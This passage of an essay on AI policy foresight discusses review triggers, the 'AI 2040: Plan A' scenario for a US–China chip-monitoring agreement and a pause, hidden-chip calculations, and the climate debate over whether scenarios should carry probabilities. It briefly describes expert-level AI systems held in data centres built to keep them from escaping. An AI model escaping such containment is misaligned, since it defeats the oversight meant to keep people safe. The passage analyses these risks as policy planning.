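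They ask for concrete triggers tied to observable events, but warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review and leaves the response open. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

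One of their triggers for reconsidering long timelines is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By the autumn of 2026, AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but staff fully delegated only about 12% of code changes to it. An official could use these figures to argue that the company had passed the threshold or that it was nowhere near it, so a review that at least considers both figures may be necessary.

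The weakness of this approach is that it can take too long. In the licensing example, nine months of work after the signpost was nearly always manageable, but 24 months usually wasn't. A review that added a year would undo most of the benefit of preparing early. Governments could agree in advance on a few cheap, reversible responses to begin at once, such as more frequent testing, and leave expensive ones for the review. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI comes within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late.

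### AI 2040 as a scenario about a choice

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the recommendation that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, starts from a policy and works out what might follow. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the proposal as a plan to slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

The Plan A scenario assumes that the American government chooses wisely. Everyone else has to behave believably and will cheat if it pays, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text. Plan A argues that China would agree to joint regulation because it shares some of America's worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would benefit it.

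Under the agreement, the two governments control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. The countries then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together, and pause in the mid-2030s when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. Those systems work on making more powerful AI safe, inside data centres designed to keep them from escaping.

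Some steps in the scenario come from calculation. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This limits how long the pause can last, and is one reason the plan doesn't simply stop AI for 50 years. Other reasons are that treaties tend to collapse and that better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on modest equipment.

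The date in the title has a weaker basis. The team speculates that people could be confident in AI's safety by around 2040, and Astral Codex Ten says the scenario places superintelligence soon afterwards only for narrative flow. If the AI systems advised waiting until 2100, humanity should wait.

The plan's starting point has already changed. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action. Four months after publication, the team had moved its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. Monitoring technology that takes one or two years to prepare, starting in November 2026, would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028. That could easily be too late for the plan as written, although an earlier pause by the companies might provide enough time. Anyone who builds a scenario on a forecast has to recheck the scenario when the forecast changes.

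One reader argued that the plan assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, and that it omits an obvious alternative, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. In a discussion of the plan by the AI Futures Project, another reader worried that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on ordinary hardware, which would make control of large data centres useless. Someone replied that the plan includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The reader still wanted restrictions on sharing research, and one of the plan's defenders answered that these would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

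A third participant would restrict the supply of chips heavily and worry less about algorithms, and thought the chip restrictions could often gain 15 to 30 years by themselves. Analysts could use exploratory modelling to run both policies under different assumptions about how much new algorithms depend on computing power and see where each one fails, though they couldn't use it to find out whether China would sign.

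### What a combined method can hide

A scenario that includes calculations can look better supported than it is, because readers may not notice which part the conclusion depends on. *AI 2040* has supplements that explain many of its assumptions, but someone who reads only the story sees a stipulation about American politics, a judgement about China and an estimate of hidden chips all presented with the same confidence.

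The secret project shows how much can depend on one unstated assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that all the world's chips would need two years to produce an intelligence explosion and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. If inspectors missed 1.5% of the chips, a secret project using them would need 16 years. If they missed 5%, it would need nine. If they missed only 1.5% but research speed rose with the cube root of computing power, it would need eight. The exponent relating research speed to computing power matters just as much here as the number of hidden chips, but readers might overlook it, and nobody has measured it well.

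Running a model thousands of times doesn't protect planners from a mistake that every run shares. Schmitt Olabisi points out that nobody can model something that nobody knows about. All 18 cases in the licensing example assume the government notices the sixth doubling when it happens. But three of the AI models in METR's study of Anthropic were unreleased, so outsiders couldn't have tested them. If companies keep their best systems private for six months, the nine-month policy effectively needs 15 months, and it fails in five cases instead of one. A large table of results can make a shared mistake harder to notice, because it looks as if the analysts have considered everything.

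Planners can partly guard against this by asking people who didn't build the model to write a future that it couldn't produce. Someone who had worked at an AI company might have mentioned the unreleased systems immediately. A careful planner would probably use scenarios to criticise the model in this way and also use the model to find scenarios, as robust decision making does.

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

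The calculation that produced 45% required a probability for a slowdown, but Sarma and colleagues think planners should spend less time debating such numbers. Climate scientists had a similar argument in 2001, after the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 and declined to say how likely any of them was.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in the journal Nature that policymakers couldn't judge how seriously to take the top of the IPCC's latest range for warming by 2100, 5.8 °C, without some idea of its probability. He warned that if the experts didn't provide one, people who knew less would make up their own.

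Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but nobody can rerun a century of social and economic history. In their view, any probabilities would be the scientists' own opinions, and presenting them as expert findings would hide the uncertainty instead of describing it.

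Later experience supports Schneider's prediction about readers. Many studies and news reports presented a path with very high emissions as "business as usual", and in 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked people in a Nature article to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. Leaving out probabilities hadn't kept readers neutral, but that doesn't show the experts of 2001 could have supplied good ones, and a confident wrong number might have misled people just as badly.

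Whether a set of scenarios should include the probability of a slowdown in AI development depends partly on who is using it. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs to know what would happen in each case, but it doesn't need a probability for its own decision. A chip manufacturer planning a factory can't choose national policy, so it does need a probability, even a rough one.

The objection about repeated experiments is also stronger against some probabilities than others. Forecasters can build a track record by predicting whether legislatures will pass particular bills, which gives them some basis for estimating the chance of a slowdown law next year. They have no comparable record for agreements between superpowers to delay a technology by a decade. A forecaster who gives a number anyway should attach it to a broad outcome, such as any agreement that delays superintelligence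 past 2035, rather than to the exact events of *AI 2040*.
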